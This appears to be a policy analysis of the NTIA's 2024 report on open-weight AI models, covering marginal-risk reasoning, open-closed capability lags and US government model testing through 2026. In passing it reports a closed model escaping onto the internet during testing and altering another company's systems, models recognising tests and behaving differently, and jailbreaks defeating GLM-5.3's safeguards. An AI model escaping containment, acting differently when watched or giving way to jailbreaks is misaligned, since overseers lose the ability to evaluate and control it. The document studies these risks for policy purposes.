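On the longer estimates from 2024, the government could have waited for a closed model to show a danger before starting work on a rule, but on any of the 2026 figures, an open model with the same capability would arrive before the rule was ready. Monitoring can still work with four to eight months of warning, but only if officials have already settled the legal basis and written the restriction. This makes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's suggestion that the government prepare export controls in advance look more important than it did in 2024.

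An average is also a risky basis for planning. Besides the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Raschka gives lags at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. A government that needed four months to respond would have been too late for three of these five models.

Officials could gain time by testing closed models before their release. The published measurements start from the day a closed model was released publicly, but as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company had a model for three months before releasing it and let the government test it at the start, officials would have three more months to act. The audits of closed models that the NTIA recommended would be much more useful if they began before release.

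Testing the open model itself leaves far less time. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which gave the British and American governments 11 days to test the model before the weights were due. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was well below the best closed models at hacking. If the results had been alarming, 11 days would hardly have been enough to repeat the tests, and an American rule might not have reached Moonshot because it is a Chinese company.

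That example also shows a problem with the NTIA's definition, which ends the runway when an open model from any country catches up. By Raschka's measure, on 3 December 2026 the best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while the best Chinese one was 93 days behind. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, nearly four weeks after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a higher general score. If the US government had used the full six months to prepare a rule and then blocked Ergo, people could still have downloaded the stronger Chinese model. The runway had already ended on general ability, though Ergo may be better at some dangerous task that a general score doesn't capture.

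### When a threshold would trigger action

The NTIA described the trigger for intervention in two ways. In one, the government "should consider intervening" when the indicators meet their thresholds. In the other, the thresholds must be crossed and the marginal risks must also substantially outweigh the marginal benefit.

The NTIA wanted officials to take full account of benefits when setting the thresholds, along with legal obstacles and the difficulty of enforcing restrictions in other countries. If officials did this well, crossing a threshold would already mean that the risks were too large. Otherwise, they would have to weigh risks against benefits after the threshold was crossed, which would leave less time to act.

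Under either reading, crossing a threshold does not require anyone to act. The agency asked officials only to consider a response, and it set no deadline. This flexibility is sensible when an indicator might be wrong, but it also means a threshold would do little to speed up a reluctant government.

The shorter the runway, the earlier the threshold has to be. Suppose officials decide that an open model able to complete 40-hour hacking projects would be unacceptable. Suppose also that their response takes ten months and the runway is four. They then have to begin six months before any closed model reaches 40 hours. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models would reach

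40 ÷ 2^(6/5.5) ≈ 19 hours

six months before they reached 40. The threshold that starts the response should therefore be about 19 hours, less than half the level that officials are worried about. If they prepared their rule in advance and could respond in two months, the four-month runway would be enough, and they could wait until a closed model actually reached 40 hours.

The calculation assumes steady progress, but capabilities sometimes jump. AISI reported that two closed models in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed since it began testing. A model might go from 15 hours to 40 in one release, leaving no warning period. Officials could allow for this by setting the threshold even lower, but they would have more false alarms and weaker evidence. Acting on weaker evidence would conflict with the agency's demand for "significant evidence of risk"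 before any restriction on access.

### The sample grid for weapons

The NTIA included one worked risk case in an appendix. In this case, AI models let more people make a weapon, and in smaller teams, which raises the chance that someone in the United States makes and uses one. The agency did not specify the weapon and suggested that evaluators might need separate cases for different kinds.

The case has two indicators. One is the level of education a person needs in order to make the weapon with a model's help. The other is how hard it is to get the materials. Under heavy regulation, for example, both buyers and sellers might need a licence, while under light regulation the government might only track purchases. Each combination has a set of possible responses, which the agency numbered:

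- 0: do nothing;
- 1: for certain kinds of model, limit both the release of weights and the use of closed versions;
- 2: make certain materials harder to get;
- 3: put security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models through an API, for certain types of data.

| Where a person can get the materials | Average person | Specialised bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Specialised master's degree | Specialised doctorate |
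|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the agency's example, a person with a specialised master's degree can use a language model to make a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions. The entry for this case is "1 or 2", which means the government should consider restricting either certain classes of models or certain materials.

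Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 combinations, but in none of those where the person needs a specialised doctorate. One reason is that the appendix covers models that give more people access to a weapon, while the agency treated sophisticated scientists creating new and more potent weapons as a separate risk. A biological design tool that only experts could use might therefore warrant restrictions under another risk case, even though this grid does not include them as an option.

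The bottom row is harder to explain. It lists restricting models as the only option when the law already controls the materials tightly and an average person could make the weapon. Leaving out more rules on the materials makes sense, since officials would gain little from them. But the row above includes controls on fine-tuning closed models, and the agency gave no reason for leaving them out here.

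The grid also omits information that officials would need. It has no indicator for team size, although smaller teams are part of the danger it describes. It doesn't cover the number of people a weapon could kill, unless evaluators draw up a separate grid for each weapon. It also has no indicator for benefits, which the agency wanted officials to consider when setting thresholds, so a popular general assistant and a model with hardly any legitimate users could occupy the same place in the grid.

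The NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration. It wanted subject experts to write the real risk cases, and advised deferring to agencies that already monitored AI risks in their own fields. So the report recommends a system of thresholds without setting any, and its recommendations don't name an agency or a deadline for setting them.

### Whether the grid measures marginal risk

The two indicators describe what a person can do with a model. Marginal risk, as the agency defined it, depends on the difference between that and what the person could do otherwise. Suppose a chemist with a master's degree can already make a weapon by following a textbook, using unregulated materials from a specialist supplier. With a new open model, the chemist can still make it, so the grid entry is "1 or 2" and officials would consider restricting models, even though the model has added nothing.

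The other two comparisons don't affect a model's place in the grid either. If the chemist could get the same help from a closed model, or from open weights already public, the new model would fail one of the agency's three conditions but stay in the same place. Option 1 also doesn't separate open from closed models, since it restricts both open weights and access to closed ones. That would be a reasonable response to a danger that both kinds of model pose equally, but the NTIA had excluded such dangers from its definition.

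The grid can also miss a real increase. Suppose 5 in 100 hobbyists could make the weapon with existing open models and 30 in 100 could with a new one. The lowest level of education at which someone can succeed is the same in both cases, so the entry doesn't change.

The appendix gives a partial answer. Evaluators would first test the most advanced open and closed models, and subject experts would then consider "the additional assistance that the model provides". An expert doing this would notice that the chemist did not need the model. The tests would also give the evaluators the information to compare open and closed models. But the agency did not tell them to make that comparison, or to compare a new open model with those already public, and it did not explain how the experts' judgement about additional assistance should affect the choice of grid entry.

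Officials could fix this by filling in the grid once for each of the agency's three baselines and once for the new open model. They might find that making a certain weapon takes a doctorate both without AI and with the best closed model and its safeguards, a master's degree with the open models already public, and only a bachelor's with the new one. The new model's marginal risk would then be the drop from a master's to a bachelor's.

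However, a grid with fixed levels can detect small increases in risk that add up over a series of releases, which a test of marginal risk can miss. Eventually one release would bring the weapon within reach of people with less education, and the grid entry would change. This is close to the limit on total risk that the agency's definition lacked. It would not be enough on its own, though, because under the agency's second description of the trigger, officials would still have to find that the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefit before considering a restriction.

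## How advocates of openness and advocates of caution judged the reasoning

Alan Davidson defended the report in interviews on 30 July 2024, the day the NTIA published it. When Axios, a news site, asked whether he expected pushback, he acknowledged that some people thought the risks were very high. But he said the agency had decided to "monitor, but not mandate" because the government could not yet measure the marginal risk of open systems "very precisely".

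This was a candid admission, since the agency had based its whole analysis on marginal risk. But the people he had in mind could agree with him about the measurement and still want developers to wait.

His slogan was also broader than the agency's written position. The title of NTIA's fact sheet that day was about not mandating *restrictions*, which leaves room for other mandates, and the report mentions some. FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks*, a news story from the same day, quotes a passage about "compelling audits, disclosures, and transparency" if appropriate, for closed models as well as open ones. Davidson told Axios that the report did not necessarily impose requirements. He expected much of the data to come through the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, and hoped that companies would share more.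 He added that requirements might ultimately be necessary.

Davidson also thought the mood had changed. He told the Associated Press that there had been "a strong narrative about risk" a year earlier, and that the report took "a more balanced view" (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now*). In an interview with Axios, he compared open models to open-source software, which people had come to see as safer because many users could look for bugs. Elizabeth Seger had questioned that analogy at the event that opened the agency's consultation, because flaws in a model are harder to fix than flaws in code. Davidson did not address her objection in the interview.

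### What supporters of openness said after publication

Several groups that favoured open models praised the report within days, some for its method as well as its conclusion. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), released the same day as the report, commends the agency for "accurately focusing on the marginal risks". Prem Trivedi, the institute's policy director, described the evidence of those risks as uncertain, as the NTIA had.

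Others made the finding sound more favourable to openness than it was. Nick Garcia, senior policy counsel at Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, said that day that the agency had correctly concluded that concrete evidence did not support many of the "purported justifications" for restricting weights. That is fair, but the agency had also said it could not tell whether the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology went further. In a statement published on 30 July by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, he said there was "much clearer evidence" of benefits than of new risks.

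If Bankston was right, the recommendation is much easier to defend, because the government would be weighing known benefits against possible harms. But the NTIA had not shown this. It rarely asked for evidence that a benefit met its three conditions, and its firmest finding was that open image generators were already causing harm.

Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*, a blog post published the same week as the report, quotes both halves of the agency's finding and supports "centering analysis on marginal risk". Mozilla mainly wanted the government to do more, including investing public money in open-source AI, helping developers work out how to release models responsibly, and giving a role to the agencies that protect civil rights and competition. Jenn Taylor Hodges, who ran Mozilla's US public policy work, told MeriTalk that more federal resources could make open-source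 AI a real counterweight to the largest technology companies.

The AI Alliance, an industry and research group that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, welcomed the decision not to restrict weights in an undated statement. It cited Meta's Llama and IBM's Granite among the examples of models that showed the value of openness. Before the report came out, the Alliance asked the agency to base regulation on independent research into reliable ways of assessing marginal risk, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Davidson's remark to Axios suggests that such methods were not yet good enough. The Alliance doesn't mention this in its statement, perhaps because the uncertainty had led to the result its members wanted.

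The Center for Cybersecurity Policy came closest to examining the burden of proof. In a post that week, it noted that the agency would consider intervening only once marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits, which it called "a relatively high standard", and that this standard applied to milder measures as well as to restrictions on weights. It did not object, and described the whole approach as consistent with sound cybersecurity policy. The comparison is only partly convincing, since Seger's objection applies to it too.

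The most detailed defence came seven weeks later, on 18 September, from Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). In *NTIA's Balanced Approach*, Venzke (2024) argued that the report amounted to more than "wait and see". He thought it was realistic to admit that nobody yet knew which harms were unique to open models or which rules would reduce them. He supported the report on the condition that the government invest in staff and in ways of assessing harm, "and soon". He also wanted the government to enforce civil rights law, pass privacy legislation, and ban uses of AI whose harms it could not reduce, such as some kinds of facial recognition.

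### Few objections to audits or to future restrictions

Developers of open models had reason to dislike NTIA's suggestion of compulsory audits and its plan to keep the option of restricting "certain future classes" of weights. The Open Technology Institute, Public Knowledge, Mozilla and the AI Alliance objected to neither in their statements. Public Knowledge welcomed building government capacity to respond to new risks, and Venzke wanted testing and auditing requirements throughout a model's development and use.

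The report's wording probably helped its reception. The agency wanted compulsory audits only where the government already had the authority to require them, and the audits would also apply to the closed models that open developers compete with. Keeping the option to restrict open weights placed no burden on developers in 2024.

Some groups had taken a harder line before the report came out. On 20 March 2024, the R Street Institute, a pro-market think tank, told the NTIA that burdensome regulation could weaken national security by causing the United States to lose its lead in computing. A week later, the Center for Data Innovation (2024) argued that restrictions on open models would slow innovation without reducing risk. It also wanted American officials to defend open models abroad. Both groups were objecting to rules the NTIA might propose and had not seen its plan to leave weights unrestricted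 and prepare to act later, so their comments don't show what they thought of that compromise.

### What advocates of caution had asked for

People who worried about open release seem to have written little detailed criticism of the finished report, perhaps partly because California's SB 1047, which would have been binding, was taking up much of their attention that summer. The best statements of the cautious position are therefore comments from the spring. These show which of the agency's premises their writers would have rejected, but not what they thought of the report itself.

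The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization that works on the risk that people lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, filed a comment with the NTIA on 27 March (MIRI, 2024). It wanted developers to publish weights only if they could be confident that this would not cause significant harm. It also thought that AI systems of the time were probably not capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, and it counted the value of outside research as a reason to make current models more open.

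MIRI and the NTIA may therefore have disagreed about very few of the models that companies could have published in 2024. MIRI wanted a good precedent for later models, but the NTIA set a different one by letting developers publish while the evidence was unclear.

The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (29 March 2024) recommends that the government get better at monitoring AI and forecasting when highly capable systems might arrive, and that it prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The NTIA adopted something close to the first recommendation and kept the second only as a possibility.

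### The choice of baseline

Accepting marginal risk as the test did not commit anyone to a particular policy. Stanford HAI (2024), based at the university where several of Kapoor's co-authors worked, asked the NTIA on 27 March to compare open models with closed ones or with existing technologies such as search engines. Its definition of marginal risk omits the words "intentional misuse" and is almost the same as the shorter of the two definitions the agency later published. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also endorsed the approach that spring but was much more worried about biological weapons. Public Knowledge later used the same comparison to argue against restrictions.

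Advocates of openness and advocates of caution mostly differed over how to interpret missing evidence, so they could accept every published result and still disagree. Garcia treated the lack of evidence for added risk as a reason to keep models open. The Center for Health Security pointed to what researchers had not yet tested.

MIRI made some marginal comparisons. It suggested that a model might help an attacker more than a search engine could, by combining information and adapting it to the user. But its test for release was whether evaluators could get the model to "meaningfully assist" with a dangerous task, and a model could fail even if closed or older open models gave the same help. The new open model in the earlier invented example adds no marginal risk under the NTIA's future-release condition, but it would probably fail MIRI's test because it helps 20 more people in 100 than search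 engines and small AI models do.

Supporters of the NTIA's baseline can fairly reply that blocking the new model would still leave people with access to the existing one. MIRI's side can answer that small increases in risk add up, and that the NTIA's condition would never block a model that is only as dangerous as one already public.

A related argument is that the government should treat open and closed models alike. The Abundance Institute told the NTIA in March 2024 that the distinction should not lead to different obligations. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, also wanted common requirements across all degrees of openness. Both were writing when special treatment for open models would most likely have meant extra restrictions.

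By August 2026 the same principle could support the cautious side. The Trump administration had started a voluntary safety review of AI models that apparently excluded open-weight ones. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued for including them, though he didn't discuss the NTIA's report. He gave the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy saw that as no reason to test it less thoroughly.

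Under its closed-model condition, the NTIA sets aside any risk that is the same for open and closed versions of a model. MacCarthy sees that equal risk as the reason to review both. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the NTIA applied its condition to policies aimed specifically at open weights. MacCarthy proposes banning any model that fails its safety assessment, whether open or closed. The marginal-risk test would not clearly rule out that proposal, since it does not single out open weights.

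One of MacCarthy's examples is weaker. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, told a Chinese open model without safeguards that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make a virus. The model answered, but MacCarthy does not report whether the answer was correct or whether Yoon could have found it with a search engine. Supporters of the marginal risk test are right to ask about both before treating such an answer as evidence of added danger.

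### The burden of proof

The sharpest conflict is over what the government should do while it does not know whether a model is dangerous. The NTIA wanted "significant evidence of risk" before restricting access to a model, while MIRI wanted confidence in safety before release. If a model had a 20% chance of being dangerous, the NTIA's standard would probably allow its release and MIRI's would probably block it.

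More testing can bring the two sides closer, but only if the tests are good. Suppose officials start from that 20%, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of danger falls to about 5%. A second test that also finds nothing lowers it to about 1%, provided the tests are independent. If both tests miss the same dangerous models, the second result adds no information and the chance stays at about 5%.

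MIRI expected shared blind spots. It argued that evaluators often do not know whether they have seen everything a model can do, because people keep finding new ways to improve a model after training. It also worried that models would recognise tests and behave differently, and mentioned an early sign of this in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues reported that such behaviour was becoming more common. MIRI wanted developers to answer three questions with scientific rigour:

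- Do the evaluations measure everything the model can do?
- Do the test tasks stand in properly for the dangerous abilities?
- Do those abilities cover all the ways the model could cause unacceptable harm?

Few developers could answer yes to all three. MIRI wrote that developers could not yet be confident that a model lacked certain capabilities, and that people could probably add them by fine-tuning. Supporters of openness can best reply that MIRI's standard, if applied strictly to capable models, would effectively ban their release until the science improved, and nobody knew how long that would take. Venzke objected to restricting releases "without evidence", and Garcia said the lost benefits would be significant. If developers cannot meet the standard, the public loses those benefits even when a model is harmless.

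MIRI would probably accept that consequence for the most powerful models. It argued that developers should not be allowed to impose extreme risks on people who have not consented to them. That argument is a strong reason to demand more evidence when the possible harm is extreme, but a much weaker reason to hold back an ordinary model whose worst likely use is fraud.

The standard may also be easier to approach than MIRI thought. MIRI wanted evaluators to try all feasible improvements to a model, and OpenAI did some of this in 2025 when it tested altered versions of gpt-oss before publishing the weights. MIRI also saw promise in "self-destructing" models, which developers train to be hard to fine-tune for specified tasks. This might keep a harmless model harmless after release, but MIRI noted that it would not make a model safe to publish if the model already had the dangerous ability.

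Supporters of openness also worried about permanent damage. Mozilla warned in its comment to the agency that "rash decisions" could irreparably damage open-source AI, and it repeated the warning after the report came out. That damage is possible, but it is less certain than MIRI's point that nobody can recall published weights.

### Whether the government would watch, and could act

Some of the support for the report depended on the monitoring being carried out. Davidson told Axios that the government and researchers could build the necessary capabilities "fairly quickly". He thought industry and the research community could do a fair amount of the work, but said evaluation was the critical part for government and needed more capacity. In defending the report, Venzke said its policy was not a "wait and see" approach, but it would become one if this investment did not come soon.

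The Center for AI Policy had asked for better forecasting and for a barrier to the release of high-risk weights, so its plan did not rely on monitoring alone. MIRI doubted that anyone could forecast capabilities well enough. It warned that developers had no principled way to predict what a model could do before training it, so a new model could "overshoot" the security measures they had prepared. A government watching for gradual progress could be caught unprepared in the same way.

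The best reply from the other side was that open models lagged behind closed ones, so officials would get some warning. MIRI estimated the lag at roughly two years by comparing Mixtral 8x7B with GPT-3.5. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security suggested in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (4 April 2024) that the lag might even grow as training became more expensive and companies more secretive. A longer lag would have made the agency's plan safer, but most measurements from 2026 fall between two and eight months.

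A warning is useful only if the government can act on it. The Center for Data Innovation had argued that restrictions would be ineffective, and compared them with past attempts to control encryption. MacCarthy discussed a 2026 version of this argument from the reporter Tony Peng, who said an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because bad actors abroad would download the weights.

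MacCarthy replied that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people break the law. Most users get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run models on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban could reach those services. A ban would push a dangerous model underground, and ordinary companies would have little reason to seek it out there.

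This is a good answer to the claim that a ban would do nothing, since a ban would reduce casual use, but the argument is less convincing for determined attackers. MacCarthy accepted that US law could not easily reach foreign companies and data centres, and proposed cooperation with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. He also wanted the United States to require safety compliance for any model sold there, which would give other countries a reason to cooperate.

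In July 2024 neither camp could know whether officials would build the monitoring system. When Axios asked Davidson whether the executive order's reporting requirement would survive a possible Trump administration, he did not answer directly, but said he was "very hopeful" that the report's approach would last, because both parties wanted to support innovation while protecting privacy, security and safety.

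## Whether the government built the monitoring the report relied on

By December 2026, the US government was regularly testing AI models for dangerous abilities and measuring how far Chinese models trailed American ones. But its detailed public evaluations of the leading open models included no thresholds for action, and it usually finished testing those models after people could download them.

| What the NTIA asked for | What existed by December 2026 |
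|---|---|
| Tests of closed models before release | Voluntary tests since late 2024 |
| Tests of some open models before release | A joint US-British test of Kimi K3, four days before the weights were due |
| Tracking of the gap between open and closed models | Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models |
| Indicators with thresholds | Many test scores, but no public score at which officials should consider acting |
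| A portfolio of risk cases | Public evaluations organised by skill, such as hacking or mathematics, not by risk case |

Officials may have done more than is publicly known, since some of this work is classified or unpublished. The NTIA did not assign any of these tasks to a particular agency, and most of the existing work began in other programmes.

### Testing before January 2025, and the revocation

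The US AI Safety Institute began much of this work. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In July 2024, days before the NTIA's report came out, the institute published draft guidance on how developers should evaluate and reduce risks. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release.

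This was close to the early warning the NTIA wanted from closed models. But the agreements were voluntary, and neither company was publishing the weights of its leading models at the time.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he ordered officials to review everything the government had done under it and to suspend or change whatever hindered American leadership in AI. The NTIA's report was not binding, so it contained nothing to repeal, and the institute remained in place.

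The main loss for monitoring was the rule requiring developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department had proposed regular reporting in September 2024 but had not finished the regulation. The NTIA had wanted the government to compel disclosures where it had the authority, and Biden's order had been the clearest example of it doing so. A later president could try again, because the Defense Production Act, which Biden relied on, is still law.

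### An export rule that left published weights alone

Five days before the revocation, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It dealt mostly with advanced chips but also placed the first US export controls on model weights. For many countries, a company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations.

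The bureau exempted published weights, however capable the model. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if the closed model's training had passed the 10^26 limit. Whether a closed model was controlled therefore depended partly on what people could already download.

The second exception follows the same logic as the NTIA's future-release condition. Keeping a closed model's weights from a foreign buyer achieves little if that buyer can download a better model for free. The exception also has the same weakness, because each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models from control, regardless of the total risk.

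Like the NTIA, the bureau left published weights unrestricted, and its reasons were similar but went further. It judged that open models were less advanced than the best closed ones and that, for the time being, the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks. Six months earlier, the NTIA had said it could not tell whether the benefits or the risks were greater.

The combination also gave companies an odd incentive to publish, because they would have needed a licence to send a powerful closed model to a data centre in a restricted country but not to publish the same weights worldwide. That is hard to justify on security grounds unless the benefits of publication are large or few companies would give away such an expensive model. The second assumption was reasonable in January 2025, because Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, then among the strongest open models, with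 less than half of 10^26 operations.

The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. Some China hawks wanted to keep it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, still recommended ways to strengthen the framework in a comment dated 15 May (FDD 2025).

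### From the Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the testing for hacking, biological and chemical risks. He also told CAISI to assess foreign AI systems, including how widely people were adopting them and whether they had security flaws or spread foreign influence.

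The White House published its AI Action Plan the following month. The administration said that open models had strategic value because they could become global standards in business and research, and that developers should decide whether to publish their models. It wanted the government to support open models, for example by giving universities and start-ups better access to computing power. The NTIA's task was to bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

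The plan's support for open models was closer to the third option in the NTIA's 2024 report, accepting or promoting openness, than to the monitoring option the NTIA had chosen. The plan did keep part of the monitoring, since it asked CAISI to test leading models for national security risks. But support for open models did not depend on the test results, and the plan set no thresholds at which the government would reconsider.

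### What CAISI measured

CAISI's most detailed public work on open weights concerns Chinese models. It changed its comparison group from one evaluation to the next.

| Model | Results published | Main models for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
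| Kimi K3 (with the British institute) | July 2026 | The best American models at hacking, GLM-5.2 |

CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that the 2025 evaluation used 19 benchmarks and traces the work to the Action Plan. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were behind on performance, cost, security and adoption, and that their censorship might also pose risks. Several of these findings are reasons for a business to avoid DeepSeek, but they are little help in judging whether publishing DeepSeek's weights helped anyone do harm, since even a slow, expensive, censored model could help someone plan an attack.

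The finding on cost did not last. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them.

To combine results from many tests, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θ_i and each task *j* a difficulty δ_j. The chance that the model solves the task is

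p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j))).

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

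CAISI used this scale to estimate that V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It describes the result as the lag between the Chinese and American frontiers, whereas the NTIA wanted the lag between closed and open models. In 2026 the two lags were similar because the strongest open models were Chinese and the strongest closed ones were American. They would differ if an American company released the weights of a leading model or if Chinese companies stopped releasing theirs. Officials who tracked only the national lag could then misjudge how long they had before a closed model's capabilities appeared in an open one.

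CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closer to the NTIA's concerns because it examines safeguards as well as ability. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model when it came out on 16 June. The model reached 21% of the milestones on a test of building working exploits from known flaws in the software that runs Chrome, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 41% for GPT-5.5. CAISI had switched off the American models' outer layer of safeguards, such as filters that block requests, to measure their full ability.

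In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit without an obviously malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

CAISI did not remove GLM-5.2's safeguards, and it acknowledged that its results were therefore a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. OpenAI had removed the safeguards from gpt-oss a year earlier. Leaving them in place probably mattered little for CAISI's exploit tests, since GLM-5.2 did not refuse those tasks. It mattered more for biology, where CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. The biology results therefore cannot show whether GLM-5.2 helped novices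 more than a search engine would.

The assessment is dated 8 July, 22 days after the release. In a report that June, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) had asked the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours. It also argued for judging risk in absolute terms, by what a model can do and not only by how far behind it is. Faster results would help defenders prepare, but even an assessment three days after a model's release would come too late to prevent that release.

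### The evaluation closest to the NTIA's test

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot AI planned to release the weights. They compared K3 with the best closed models and with GLM-5.2, which had been the best open model at hacking in June. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is almost exactly what the NTIA's future-release condition requires.

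| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit-building score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 |

K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in and told it to. They noted that the simulated network had a planted route to the target, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

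K3 therefore improved on what people could already download by eight percentage points on one test and six steps on the other. It was much less capable than the closed models, but it did not necessarily pose less risk. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which an ordinary user would face. They encountered no outer safeguards with K3, and its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so a hacker whom a closed model refuses would be better off using K3.

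The only missing baseline was the NTIA's comparison with older technology, such as what a hacker could do with free tools and no AI. With it, officials would have had all three comparisons before the weights came out. They still would not have known how to act on the results, because nobody had announced how many extra steps would be too many.

Z.ai, the developer of the next important open model, did more than any government to slow its release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it. CAISI's assessment came on 17 September, after the model was public, and found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests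 and never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. If that is right, the closed-model condition clearly applies, because an equally capable model behind working safeguards would have helped attackers less.

### A federal review that exempts open models

Trump moved back towards testing in June 2026, when he signed an executive order on the security risks of AI. The order lets the government access certain models in the 30 days before release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Officials described the details to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August.

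Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the review would cover only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability on benchmarks, and that open-weight models from US companies were exempt. Submission was voluntary, though executives thought skipping it would be risky. Hess (2026) noted in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

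One part of this, the 30 days of early access, fits well with the NTIA's plan to use closed models as an early warning. If an evaluation takes a month, officials could finish testing a closed model by the day it comes out and use the whole policymaking runway to make a rule. If the runway is four months and a rule takes one month to put into force, they would have three months to spare instead of two.

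The exemption is harder to defend. An open model well behind the best closed ones would not count as state-of-the-art, so the review would leave it out even without the exemption. The exemption matters only when an American open model is among the best at hacking, which is when a test before release would be most useful. Xinhua reported that open models might have to undergo review later if their abilities jumped, but by then the more capable model would already be public.

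The review also concentrates on hacking, so a closed model that was exceptionally good at biology but ordinary at hacking might never qualify for it. The "state-of-the-art" standard rises as the best models improve. It determines which models the government tests but doesn't set a limit on how much danger the government will accept.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They began the investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor, and later added DoorDash. These companies used Chinese models for tasks such as customer assistance and coding.

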